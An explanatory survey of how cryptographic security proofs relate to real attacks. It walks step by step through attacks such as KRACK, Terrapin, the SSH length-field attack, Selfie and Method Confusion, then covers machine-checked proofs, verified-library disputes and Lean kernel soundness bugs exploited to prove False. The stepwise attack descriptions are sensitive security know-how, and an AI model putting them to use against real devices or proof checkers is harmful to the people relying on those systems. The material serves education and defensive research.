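The third step works because the formulas for adding and doubling points do not use the constant term of the curve's equation. Take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 and the point (5, 1). The altered point (5, 0) is instead on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 1. A device that doesn't check the point will calculate on this second curve without any error. There, (5, 0) is its own negative, so adding it to itself gives zero.

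The simple attack makes the pairing fail if one of the secret numbers is odd. An attacker who also intercepts the later messages can raise the success rate to 50%. The attacker uses a check value sent by Alice's device to learn which of two possible keys it has, and guesses which of two keys Bob's device has. In this version, the attacker may have to decrypt and re-encrypt all traffic between the devices for the rest of the session.

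Either device could have prevented the attack by checking that the point it received was on the curve. With this check, computing the six-digit number from x alone is harmless, because at most two points on the curve have the same x. These differ only in sign, and changing the sign of A or B does not change the x-coordinate of the shared point. The specification listed this check as one of three optional precautions. Most manufacturers chose another, replacing the device's secret number after a certain number of pairings, which doesn't help because the attack needs only one.

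Biham and Neumann found the flaw in chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel and in Android's Bluetooth software. They tested these products with a modified USB adapter that made the substitutions itself, rather than by intercepting a pairing over the air. The cheap interception tools they found did not yet support Bluetooth 4.2. The manufacturers released patches, and the specification now requires devices to deal with such points.

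### WPA2 and the key installed twice

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new session key. It then encrypts its data with that key, usually in CCMP mode, which needs a different nonce for every packet. The device uses a counter to keep the nonces different, and sets the counter to its starting value when it installs the key.

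He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved that Wi-Fi's four-message handshake keeps the session key secret and confirms both parties' identities. A separate proof showed that CCMP encryption is secure if no nonce repeats under the same key.

In 2017 Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker can make the nonces repeat:

1. Copy the access point on another radio channel, with the same hardware address, and relay messages between it and the victim. A different address would not work, because the session key depends on it.
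2. Let the first three messages through. The victim sends the fourth message, installs the key, and begins to send data with nonce 1. Block the fourth message.
3. Wait for the access point to send the third message again, since it has received no reply. Forward this copy.
4. The victim accepts it, installs the same key again, and resets its counter. The next data packet uses nonce 1 a second time.

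With CCMP, the attacker can then decrypt packets and take over unencrypted web connections. With GCMP, which uses GCM, they can also forge packets, because repeated nonces let them recover GCM's authentication key.

The attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either party in the handshake, so everything He and colleagues had proved was still true. Vanhoef wrote that the two proofs "were never combined" and that neither model specified when a device should install the key. According to the abstract of the 2005 paper, the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". Resending a lost message is a simple strategy of this kind, but the theorem was about the key and the identities, and the damage occurred in the encryption that followed. *Falling through the KRACKs*, a 2017 blog post on the attack, similarly notes that the handshake had been formally analysed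 "for some definition of the term".

The standard required devices to accept the repeated third message. Windows and iOS did not follow that rule, so the attack on the four-message handshake did not work on them, though a related attack on the key for group messages did. On Linux and Android, some versions of the Wi-Fi software also erased the session key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested, and then installed the erased key, which was all zeros, when the third message arrived again. About half of Android phones at the time ran an affected version.

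### SSH and the encrypted length field

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers. Each SSH packet begins with a four-byte length field, which SSH encrypts along with the message. The sender also computes a MAC over a packet counter and the unencrypted packet.

In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found that SSH was vulnerable to the attack on predictable IVs that BEAST later used against TLS. They proposed several small changes and proved the resulting versions secure. Their model was strict in that it also counted replayed and reordered packets as breaks, but in it the receiver got each ciphertext in one piece and answered with either a message or a rejection.

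A real receiver gets a stream of bytes and doesn't know where a packet ends until it has decrypted the length field. It therefore has to act on decrypted data before it can check the MAC. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson used this to recover plaintext from OpenSSH, the most common SSH software. Against CBC encryption with AES, their attack works as follows:

1. Capture a ciphertext block C from an SSH connection, and send it to the receiver as the first block of a new packet.
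2. The receiver decrypts C and takes the first 32 bits as the length of the packet. OpenSSH rejects lengths above 2¹⁸, so a random value passes with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁴. If it passes, the first 14 bits must be zero.
3. OpenSSH next checks that the length fits a whole number of blocks. One value in 16 passes.
4. The receiver now waits for the rest of the packet. Send it one block at a time until the MAC check fails and the connection ends. The number of blocks reveals the length, and so all 32 bits.

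The attacker then XORs out the ciphertext block that precedes C in its new position and XORs in the block that originally preceded it, as in the padding attacks on TLS. This gives the first 32 bits of the secret plaintext. The attack recovers 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴ and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸.

A failed attempt ends the connection, so recovering four bytes takes about 262,000 connections on average. This is practical only if the victim's software keeps reconnecting and sends the same secret in the same place. But the 2002 theorem ruled out attacks with such a high probability of success. The attack also worked in principle against one of the versions that Bellare and his co-authors had proved secure.

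In 2010 Paterson and Watson published a new proof for SSH with counter mode. Counter mode XORs the message with a stream of bits that depends on the position in the traffic, so a block moved to a new position decrypts to unrelated bits. In their model, the attacker can deliver a ciphertext in pieces and watch when the receiver reacts. In 2016 Albrecht, Paterson and two colleagues extended this approach to three newer encryption modes, using detailed descriptions of OpenSSH's code. They also found about 20,000 servers on which a new attack bypassed OpenSSH's defence against the 2009 attack.

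### Terrapin and the packet counter

The proofs of 2010 and 2016 start when both sides have a new key and their packet counters agree. SSH starts counting earlier, during the unencrypted handshake, and does not reset the counters when encryption begins. Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk exploited this in the Terrapin attack, which they published in December 2023:

1. During the handshake, insert a message of the type "ignore" into the traffic from the server to the client. The client discards it but adds one to its counter.
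2. Let the handshake finish. The two sides confirm a hash of certain handshake messages, but the inserted message is not among them.
3. Delete the first encrypted packet from the server. The client is expecting the number of the second packet, because it counted the extra message, so it accepts the second packet as valid.

The attacker learns no plaintext but has removed a packet from the start of a supposedly protected connection without either side noticing. This packet often lists the server's optional features. Without it, the client may use a weaker signature algorithm for login or turn off a defence that hides keystroke timing. In the SSH library AsyncSSH, further bugs let the attacker log a victim in to the attacker's own account.

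The Terrapin attack works against ChaCha20-Poly1305, one of the modes covered by a 2016 security proof, because that mode takes its nonce from the packet counter. GCM is not vulnerable because SSH gives it a separate counter that starts with the new key. In an internet scan, about 77% of SSH servers supported at least one mode that was exploitable in practice. The fix resets the packet counters when encryption begins and ends the connection if an unexpected message arrives during the initial handshake. It works only if both client and server support it.

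In April 2025 the same three researchers and Marcel Maehren reported a more serious message-order flaw in the SSH server that comes with the programming language Erlang. The server accepted messages before login that it should have accepted only afterwards, so anyone who could connect to it could run commands. The SSH specification forbids this, and a proof about the protocol assumes that the software follows the specification.

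### Selfie and a key with two roles

TLS 1.3 usually identifies a server by its certificate, but two devices can instead use a secret key shared in advance. Each proves that it knows the key by computing a MAC with it, and neither has to state its name. Earlier proofs for this mode assumed that each key belongs to one client and one server. But in a peer-to-peer network, either device may act as client or server with the same key.

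In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on such networks, which they called Selfie:

1. Alice, acting as a client, opens a connection to Bob.
2. The attacker redirects her messages to the server program on Alice's own machine.
3. That program recognizes the key, confirms the MAC, and sends a valid reply.
4. The attacker passes the reply to Alice's client, which accepts it as Bob's.

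The attacker needs Alice's server program to produce the server's messages. Returning Alice's own messages to her would fail because TLS derives different MAC keys for the client and the server. The attacker cannot read the traffic, but Alice is wrong about whom she is talking to. If she sends Bob a backup of her files, for example, it may be saved on her own machine instead of his.

Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL and added the missing assumption to the security model. The simplest remedy is to use each key in only one direction, as 2022 guidance for TLS advises. The alternative is to include the parties' identities when deriving the key. This follows the principle Lowe had cited for Needham-Schroeder, that a message should name a participant whose identity is essential to its meaning.

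### What a composition theorem requires

Composition theorems are meant to let cryptographers prove each part of a system secure separately and then combine the results. The best-known framework is universal composability, which Ran Canetti published in 2001. It compares a protocol with an ideal service, such as a trusted party that hands Alice and Bob a random shared key. The protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, there is an attack on the ideal service that no surrounding program could tell apart from the original. That program chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs, and communicates with the attacker throughout. A designer can then prove a larger system secure as if it used the ideal service, and the theorem guarantees that the system remains secure when the real protocol replaces that service.

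The basic theorem's guarantee applies only if protocols that run side by side share no secret keys or other internal state. John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier and David Wagner showed in 1997 that, given a secure protocol, an attacker can often design a second one that looks strong by itself but breaks the first if people use the same keys for both. Later theorems allow some sharing, but only in ways that the proof describes. Some tasks cannot satisfy the definition without a trusted setup. For example, Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two parties cannot commit to a value in a universally composable way unless they already share something trustworthy, such as a public random string.

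A theorem that combines a key exchange with encryption requires the key exchange to deliver each key once and the encryption to start from a new state. WPA2 violated the first requirement by delivering the same key twice, and SSH violated the second by carrying a counter over from the handshake. A composition proof for the full system would have had to state these requirements, which might have led someone to check them. In their 2005 proof for WPA2, He and colleagues used a composition method to combine separate proofs for sections of the protocol, but those sections only set up keys and did not include the encryption of data.

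Checking that each part meets the conditions can take a lot of work. *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11* proves that the framework companies use for logging in to Wi-Fi is sound if its components meet certain criteria. Another proof is needed to show that one such component, based on TLS, meets them.

Bluetooth has the same difficulty with its different ways of pairing. In one, the owner compares two six-digit numbers, and in another, the owner reads a number from one device and types it into the other. In 2021 Maximilian von Tschirschnitz and colleagues published an attack called Method Confusion, in which the attacker uses comparison with one device and typing with the other. The first device shows a number and asks for confirmation. The attacker, who took part in computing this number, uses it as the code for the second device. The owner sees a number on the first device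 and a request for one on the second, types the number into the second, and has paired both devices with the attacker.

Fischlin and Sanina (2021) note that earlier analyses, including Lindell's, often considered only one pairing method at a time. They say that attacks like Method Confusion make it impossible to prove that the full set of methods is a secure authenticated key exchange. They proved a weaker guarantee, that later connections are secure if no attacker interfered with the first one. In 2025 other researchers found that several proposed repairs for Method Confusion were vulnerable to new variants of the attack, partly because the models behind the repairs did not cover repeated pairing attempts or pairings that only one device completes.

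The WPA2 standard has more than 3,000 pages, and Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, found that attackers could still force devices to reinstall a group key by combining handshake messages with those of a power-saving mode. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, judged that such interactions offered "little hope for modular reasoning", so they modelled the handshakes, the power-saving mode and the encryption together. Theirs was the first model detailed enough to detect the 2017 attacks. They used it to give the first formal argument that the patches worked, three years after manufacturers had begun to install them.

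## Machine-checked proofs and what they still leave to trust

Bellare and Rogaway complained of unverifiable proofs and warned that cryptography "may be approaching a crisis of rigor". They proposed writing security games as short programs, so that readers could check each step of a proof. In 2005 Shai Halevi suggested having a computer do the routine part of this checking. Researchers have since built tools that do this and used them to confirm some published proofs and find gaps in others.

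### One step in a chain of games

A game-based proof starts with the real security game and changes it a little at a time until no attacker can win except by luck. For each change, the author bounds how much the attacker's chance of winning can shift. The sum of these bounds limits the attacker's advantage in the real game.

Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 paper on random oracles contains a simple example. The sender picks a random r and encrypts a message m as the pair f(r), G(r) ⊕ m, where f is a trapdoor permutation and G is a random oracle. An eavesdropper plays the chosen-ciphertext game without the decryption oracle. The proof uses three games:

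1. In the real game, the ciphertext is f(r), G(r) ⊕ m.
2. The referee replaces G(r) with a fresh random string g, unrelated to the oracle. The ciphertext is f(r), g ⊕ m.
3. The referee sends f(r), u, where u is a random string. The ciphertext no longer depends on the message, so the eavesdropper guesses right exactly half the time.

The second and third games look identical to the attacker, because adding a fixed m only rearranges the possible values of g. If m = 10, the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 10, 11, 00 and 01. The attacker can tell the first game from the second only by querying G at r, so its chances in the two games differ by at most the probability of that query. An attacker that makes the query has inverted f, and a solver can find the right query by applying f to each one.

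EasyCrypt is a proof assistant for arguments like this. The user writes the games as programs and states a relation between them. For the first step, the relation is that the two oracles agree everywhere except at r. EasyCrypt checks that the relation holds at the start. It also checks that every oracle call, except a call for r, preserves the relation and returns the same answer in both games. The result covers every attacker, because an attacker can affect the games only through these calls.

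If the attacker also has a decryption oracle, the relation must still hold after decryption requests. The original OAEP argument would have failed at this point, because a submitted ciphertext can share its r with the target. CryptoVerif, which Bruno Blanchet introduced in the mid-2000s, needs less input from the user because it searches for the chain of games itself, using a fixed list of valid transformations.

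### Full Domain Hash and OAEP

Blanchet and David Pointcheval presented a computer-generated security proof for Full Domain Hash at Crypto 2006. Koblitz and Menezes recount that Neal Koblitz compared it with the 1993 proof and found it far less satisfactory. The generated proof did not simulate the exchange between solver and forger, and Koblitz thought it only formalized an intuitive argument. It also loses a factor of about the number of hash queries, but only because it allows for the function f being easier to invert at some values than at others. Koblitz doubted that the program could reproduce Coron's better bound.

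In 2009 Santiago Zanella Béguelin and colleagues checked both the original reduction and Coron's using CertiCrypt, a framework for the general-purpose proof assistant Coq. Their work showed that a machine-checked proof could establish Coron's bound, though not that Blanchet's program could do so. Koblitz's main complaint did not apply to this work, because people had written the argument and the computer only checked it.

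In 2011 Gilles Barthe and colleagues used CertiCrypt to prove that OAEP is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks in the random oracle model for any partial-domain one-way permutation, the condition that Fujisaki and colleagues had introduced. They also corrected small errors that remained in the published proofs. In 2013 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues proved the security of compiled code for RSA-OAEP, in a model where the attacker also sees which branches the program takes.

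Specialists had to spell out the steps of CertiCrypt proofs in Coq, which took a great deal of work. Barthe's group introduced EasyCrypt in 2011 to reduce this effort by passing routine steps to automatic provers.

### Gaps in the proofs for new signature standards

Formalization exposed a gap in the security proofs for Dilithium, the signature scheme behind NIST's ML-DSA standard. Dilithium uses the Fiat-Shamir transform, but if the signer's answer to the challenge would reveal something about her secret key, she discards the attempt and starts again.

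A security proof has to simulate a signer's signatures without the secret key. Several published proofs simulated only the successful signing attempts. But discarded attempts also use hash values, and because those attempts were rejected, some of their hash values are more likely than others. A simulator that omits these attempts leaves the hash values uniformly random, so the simulated game differs slightly from the real one.

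Manuel Barbosa and colleagues found this gap when they tried to formalize one of the proofs, and reported it in 2023. The original authors confirmed it, and there seemed to be no simple fix. Barbosa and colleagues wrote new proofs showing that Dilithium's claimed security level still holds. They checked the proof for the ordinary random oracle model in EasyCrypt, but wrote the proof for attackers who can query the oracle with a quantum computer only by hand.

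Human readers were the first to find an error in the security proofs of the hash-based signature schemes XMSS and SPHINCS+. In 2020 Mikhail Kudinov, Evgeniy Kiktenko and Aleksey Fedorov noticed a flaw in the proof for a one-time signature used in both schemes, which left them without a tight security proof. Andreas Hülsing and Kudinov repaired the proof for SPHINCS+ in 2022, but that repair gave too weak a result for XMSS. In 2023 Barbosa and colleagues completed the XMSS proof by treating the message hash as a random oracle, and checked it in EasyCrypt, including the step that had been wrong. A machine-checked proof for all of SPHINCS+ followed in 2024.

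### ML-KEM from theorem to machine code

The work on ML-KEM connects a security proof to the program that runs. Almeida and Pacheco (2023), in *Formally verifying Kyber Episode IV*, described the first verified implementations of Kyber and, to their knowledge, of any quantum-resistant scheme. They wrote a specification in EasyCrypt that closely follows the pseudocode submitted to NIST, and programs in Jasmin, a language close to assembly. *Formally verifying Kyber Episode V* (2024) added a security proof for ML-KEM. Together with the Jasmin compiler, this gives a chain of four claims:

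1. Anyone who wins the chosen-ciphertext game against the specification can solve a version of learning with errors, if the hash functions behave like random oracles.
2. Two Jasmin programs compute what the specification says.
3. The assembly code that the Jasmin compiler produces does what the Jasmin programs do.
4. The processor carries out the assembly code as the compiler's model says.

The first three claims have machine-checked proofs. The fourth is an assumption about hardware, and the security proof also assumes that learning with errors is hard. The proof bounds the probability that decryption fails, which matters because attackers can learn from failures. In a paper on the related scheme FrodoKEM, Barbosa, Kannwischer and colleagues (2025) note other machine-checked proofs of Kyber's correctness and its security against eavesdroppers.

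### Bugs at the edge of verified libraries

Most verified cryptographic libraries come with proofs about their code, but not proofs that their algorithms are secure. For example, the proofs for HACL*, whose code Firefox and Linux use, show that its programs handle memory safely and match a mathematical description of each algorithm.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes where bugs have appeared in HACL*. A compiler turns 245,000 lines of verified F* code into 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, most bugs were in the unverified part, for instance in code that handles byte order on different processors. Twice the developers found an error in the mathematical description itself and had to change both the code and the proofs.

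Karthikeyan Bhargavan worked on HACL* and co-founded Cryspen, which develops libcrux, a newer library in Rust. On 5 February 2026, Nadim Kobeissi's consultancy, Symbolic Software, published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", says that the company responded by blocking the consultancy's GitHub account and closing its proposed fixes.

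A week later Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He traced one recent bug to a fallback routine he had written, which never ran on his test machines, and another to an unverified wrapper around HACL* code. He also said that libcrux was a young library and that its documentation listed which parts had proofs.

By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had raised the count to thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One was a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's new quantum-resistant protocol. Another was a counter overflow that caused nonces to repeat, and a third was a missing mandatory check in a key exchange.

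The other four were in verified specifications and proofs. For ML-KEM, Kobeissi reported a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof about converting data to bytes. For ML-DSA, a wrong description of multiplication invalidated proofs about code that uses AVX2, a set of fast processor instructions. Those proofs relied on axioms, statements the checker accepts without proof.

Bhargavan's statement and these four findings conflict less than they seem to. A program can give right answers even if its specification is wrong, but the proof then no longer shows that they are right. Users choose a verified library for that assurance, so Kobeissi is justified in counting such errors as failures of verification. He found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified library, though the two projects differed in how well they documented and rechecked their proofs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity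 Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post critical of Cryspen, quotes Bhargavan's admission to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

The proofs about libcrux also rely on the tool hax, which translates its Rust code into F* in 35 phases, because they are about the F* version. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) argues that some phases distort security-relevant behaviour, so a proof about the F* version may not apply to the Rust code. Bhargavan warns that compilers can turn libcrux's constant-time code into code that branches on secrets, and that the proofs do not rule this out.

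### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A machine-checked proof also depends on the program that checks it. Cryspen has begun trying the proof assistant Lean for some of its proofs, and Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, reports that Microsoft uses the proof assistant to verify algorithms in its cryptographic library. Lean limits what users must trust by leaving the final check to a small part of its code, the kernel.

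On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker.

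Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug involved nested inductive types. An inductive type is a type of data that users define by listing the ways to build it. A tree, for instance, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because trees appear inside the list. The kernel's check failed in four steps:

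1. To process a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that combines the container (here, the list) with the new type.
2. Some containers have a "phantom" parameter, which no part of their contents mentions.
3. Phantom parameters disappear from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expressions in those positions.
4. An attacker could put an invalid expression there and use it to prove False, the statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

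Lean's usual front end rejects such an expression, so an attacker has to send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura called the problem an implementation bug and said Lean's underlying theory was sound.

The version of nanoda that accepted the proof did check phantom parameters, but it had an unrelated bug in its check of projections, which extract one component of a structure. Kumar's proof put an expression that exploited this bug where Lean's kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the report on Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

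On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released the same day, advised people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. The two bugs in this case were indeed different, but one proof exploited both. Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, but less well against someone who searches for a bug in each.

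Such searches have become easier. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean's developers had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used internal models to find three more ways to prove False. One depended on how the kernel cached the results of equality tests. The test can miss cases, so it may accept A = B and B = C but reject A = C. The kernel stored accepted pairs in groups and treated everything in a group as equal, so the result of a test could depend on which tests had run before it. Another used an overflow in a 32-bit memory-management counter, which an attacker could exploit on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. All three needed specially constructed input, so they threaten people who check proofs from untrusted sources more than people who write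 their own.

### Errors that no checker can find

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had often seen work spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he declined to gloat over the Collatz case, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. The errors that Kobeissi reported in libcrux's specifications are closer to the problems Paulson listed than the Lean bug is.

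*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a small example of a misleading theorem. A user redefines the plus sign for natural numbers to mean multiplication, then proves 1 + 0 = 0. Lean is right to accept the proof, because 1 times 0 is 0. But Lean still prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0, so a reader who does not know about the redefinition will misunderstand it.

Machine checking can catch missing steps and false lemmas, such as those in the proofs for OCB2 and GCM. With verified code, it can also eliminate many differences between a specification and a program. It makes a loose bound precise but not tighter, and it could not have shown that SIKE's hardness assumption was false. Machine-checking the earlier TLS 1.3 proofs would also not have revealed the Selfie attack if the proofs had kept their assumption that each key belongs to one client and one server. But formalization forces authors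 to write such assumptions down, so others can question them.

### The cost of a proof in 2026

In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan estimates that each verified component of TLS took PhD students many years of work. About 90% of that time went into proving that C and assembly code handles memory safely. Rust's compiler now checks much of this automatically. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) uses case studies to argue that it is often practical for authors who publish theorems to have the proofs checked by computer.

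AI systems have since reduced the cost much further, at least in mathematics. De Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that verifying a program used to cost ten times as much as writing it. He said that Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and that AI did it in 11 days. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof within a day, using several checkers. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

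These examples do not measure how much work a new game-based security proof takes. Their theorems also have short statements compared with their proofs. The statement of a security theorem such as the one for ML-KEM includes a full specification and a security game, and someone still has to judge whether these describe the real system.

Nobody can read 17 million lines, so an error in an AI-generated proof could go unnoticed for longer. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result, and that experts will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

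kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built an implementation of the compression library zlib and proved it correct in Lean. Testing then found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in a part of the code that nobody had written a specification for, and it let an attacker make the program stop working. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs compiled Lean programs.

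## The dispute over what provable security delivers

A program can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to decide how far to rely on the theorem. Cryptographers have argued over this since Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at “Provable Security”*, told a general mathematical audience that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics was "of limited relevance" to the security of public-key systems. Neal Koblitz, a mathematician who helped invent elliptic-curve cryptography, went on to write a series of "Another Look" papers with Alfred Menezes.

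### The objection to the word "proof"

Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" to "proof". To most people, a proof means certainty, and also something long and technical that outsiders don't expect to read or question, whereas any well-educated person may try to follow an argument and doubt it. They fear that a claimed proof discourages further study of a protocol, and that engineers will not realize how idealized its assumptions are. As an example of overconfidence, they cite Victor Shoup, who later found the gap in the OAEP proof. He wrote in the late 1990s that a reduction leaves only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem" and rules out even shortcuts nobody has imagined.

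They base the rest of their case on the record of flawed proofs, tailor-made assumptions and loose bounds. They conclude that confidence in a system should come largely from old-fashioned cryptanalysis and sound engineering, and they want cryptographers to drop the terms "proof of security" and "provable security".

They want to keep the proofs. They grant that proofs make authors more precise and complete, and that ruling out some kinds of attack lets testers concentrate on others. A failed proof can also improve a design, because the step the author cannot prove may be open to attack, and changing it may fix both problems. They also cite Brian Snow, formerly of the NSA, for the point that proofs help attackers too by showing them which attacks are a waste of time.

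### Safety margins and a stolen lottery ticket

Their most practical warning is that a designer may save time by leaving out a step that the proof does not need, even though that step would have stopped an attack outside the model.

The standard definition of a secure signature, from 1984, requires that nobody but Alice can sign in her name. It does not prevent someone from passing off Alice's signature as his own, because doing so seemed pointless with signatures on paper. But suppose players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers, and the winner claims the prize by showing a certified public key that verifies the winning signature. If Bob can make a new key that also verifies Alice's winning signature, he can claim the prize before she does.

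This is easy with a signature scheme that Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin designed to avoid random oracles. Alice's public key consists of a modulus n and a number t. Her signature on a message with hash h is the number s for which

s^h = t mod n.

Bob picks any modulus n′ and sets t′ = s^h mod n′. For example, if n = 77, t = 47 and h = 7, Alice's signature is s = 5, because 5⁷ = 78,125, which is 47 modulo 77. If Bob picks n′ = 161, he gets t′ = 78,125 mod 161 = 40. Alice's signature is then valid under Bob's key (161, 40) as well as her own.

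Bob has not forged anything under Alice's key, so the security theorem still holds. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent resist this attack. The usual versions of it fail if signers must include their public key in the message, but neither the 1984 definition nor the common signature standards require this. In 2015 a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, turned out to be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any site. The designers fixed the protocol before anyone used it.

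Shai Halevi and Hugo Krawczyk's security proof for their password protocol considered only a single user and required only a weak form of chosen-ciphertext security from the encryption. Boyarsky then constructed an encryption scheme that met this requirement but exposed Alice's password to an attacker who watched her log in and then posed as a second user. Koblitz and Menezes consider full chosen-ciphertext security a safety margin worth keeping here, even though the original proof did not require it.

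### Goldreich's case for rigour

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, gave the fullest reply in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He agreed that "provable security" is an odd term, but for the opposite reason. He thought that in science, people should claim a system is secure only if they can establish it, so "provable" adds nothing.

Goldreich's main argument is that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and tries to put the system into states the designer did not foresee. He therefore gives little weight to the designer's intuition about normal conditions, and only slightly more to a defence against a list of known attacks. He thinks designers can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computing power, and that they need exact definitions and inferences that hold whatever the attacker does. Rigour is valuable in every science, but he calls it "indispensable" in cryptography.

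Timing and power attacks are awkward for this argument because the attackers had more information than the models allowed, though no more computing power. Goldreich blames a bad definition in such cases, not the proof. In his first example, "secure" means only that nobody can find the key, so a cipher that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged is secure. In his second, it means that nobody can recover the whole message, so a cipher may leave half of it unencrypted. He finds it amazing that anyone blamed the proofs after others broke schemes proved secure under definitions like these.

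He also objects to how Koblitz and Menezes use theorems they accept. They take a scheme with a proof, alter it slightly or replace its random oracle with a real hash function, and, because the change looks minor, assume the scheme stays secure. But if the proof uses the part they changed, it doesn't apply to the new scheme. Similar-looking problems can also differ greatly in difficulty. Factoring polynomials is easy, for example, while factoring integers seems to be hard.

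Goldreich holds that a reduction lets people base their trust in a complicated claim on their trust in a simple one. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, convince a verifier of a statement and reveal nothing else. Their existence for hard problems is counterintuitive, but it follows from the existence of one-way functions, which most people find easy to believe in.

The essay's title compares the two critics to post-modernists, and Goldreich calls both camps "reactionary". Koblitz and Menezes later felt obliged to say that they are not post-modernists and that they believe in scientific progress.

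### The letters of 2007

*The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* (Koblitz, 2007), an article in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, brought the dispute to a wider public. Several prominent theorists sent angry letters.

Katz wrote that proofs in cryptography are as meaningful as any in mathematics. A scheme with a valid proof can still fall to an attack, because the proof refers to a definition and no single definition suits every environment. Most results depend on unproven assumptions, but this is unavoidable until someone settles whether P equals NP. Mistakes happen more often than cryptographers would like, but he thought this called for better quality control. He read Koblitz as telling cryptographers to give up on proofs because they could not write correct ones, and called this "snobbery at its purest". In *The Koblitz Controversy*, on a blog, Katz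 (2007) was milder about Koblitz's earlier papers with Menezes. He disliked their tone and conclusions but thought they contained some valid points.

Koblitz and Menezes later adopted Katz's phrase, writing that it would indeed be snobbery to reject proofs in cryptography just because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics.

In his *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, Barak proposed asking of any security theorem what exactly it states, whether there is reason to believe its assumptions, and whether its proof is correct. He accepted that cryptography might have somewhat more "crazy" assumptions and wrong proofs than other areas of mathematics, but expected this to improve as the field matured. In his view, the hard part is modelling attackers, which designers have to do with or without a proof.

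In the *Letters to the Editor* of the Notices of the AMS, Avi Wigderson described the benefit of provable security as reducing a confusing situation with several hostile parties to a clean question about one function. Koblitz replied there that Wigderson had accused him of slander without identifying a single false statement.

Some readers sided with Koblitz. In *Mathematicians vs. Cryptographers*, Schneier (2007) could not disagree that cryptographers talk about provable security too often and are careless in their research. He added that cryptographers trained in computer science are less rigorous than mathematicians but design much more practical systems.

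### Two accounts of HMQV

Both sides cited HMQV, Krawczyk's variant of MQV, as evidence for their position. Koblitz and Menezes think it shows the danger of dropping a check that seems unnecessary for the proof.

Krawczyk gave a different account in his *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*. He had tried to prove MQV secure and failed, and the obstacles corresponded to real weaknesses, some of them already known. He then changed the protocol until he could prove the result, HMQV, secure. He argued that understanding why a design works lets designers "eliminate safety margins" that people add when they are unsure of it. HMQV no longer relied on certification authorities to check that public keys were valid or that their owners held the matching private keys, which commercial authorities may find hard to do. After Menezes found the gap in the proof, the core protocol needed no change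 and some extensions needed one additional test. Krawczyk said that HMQV was at least as fast as MQV even with this test.

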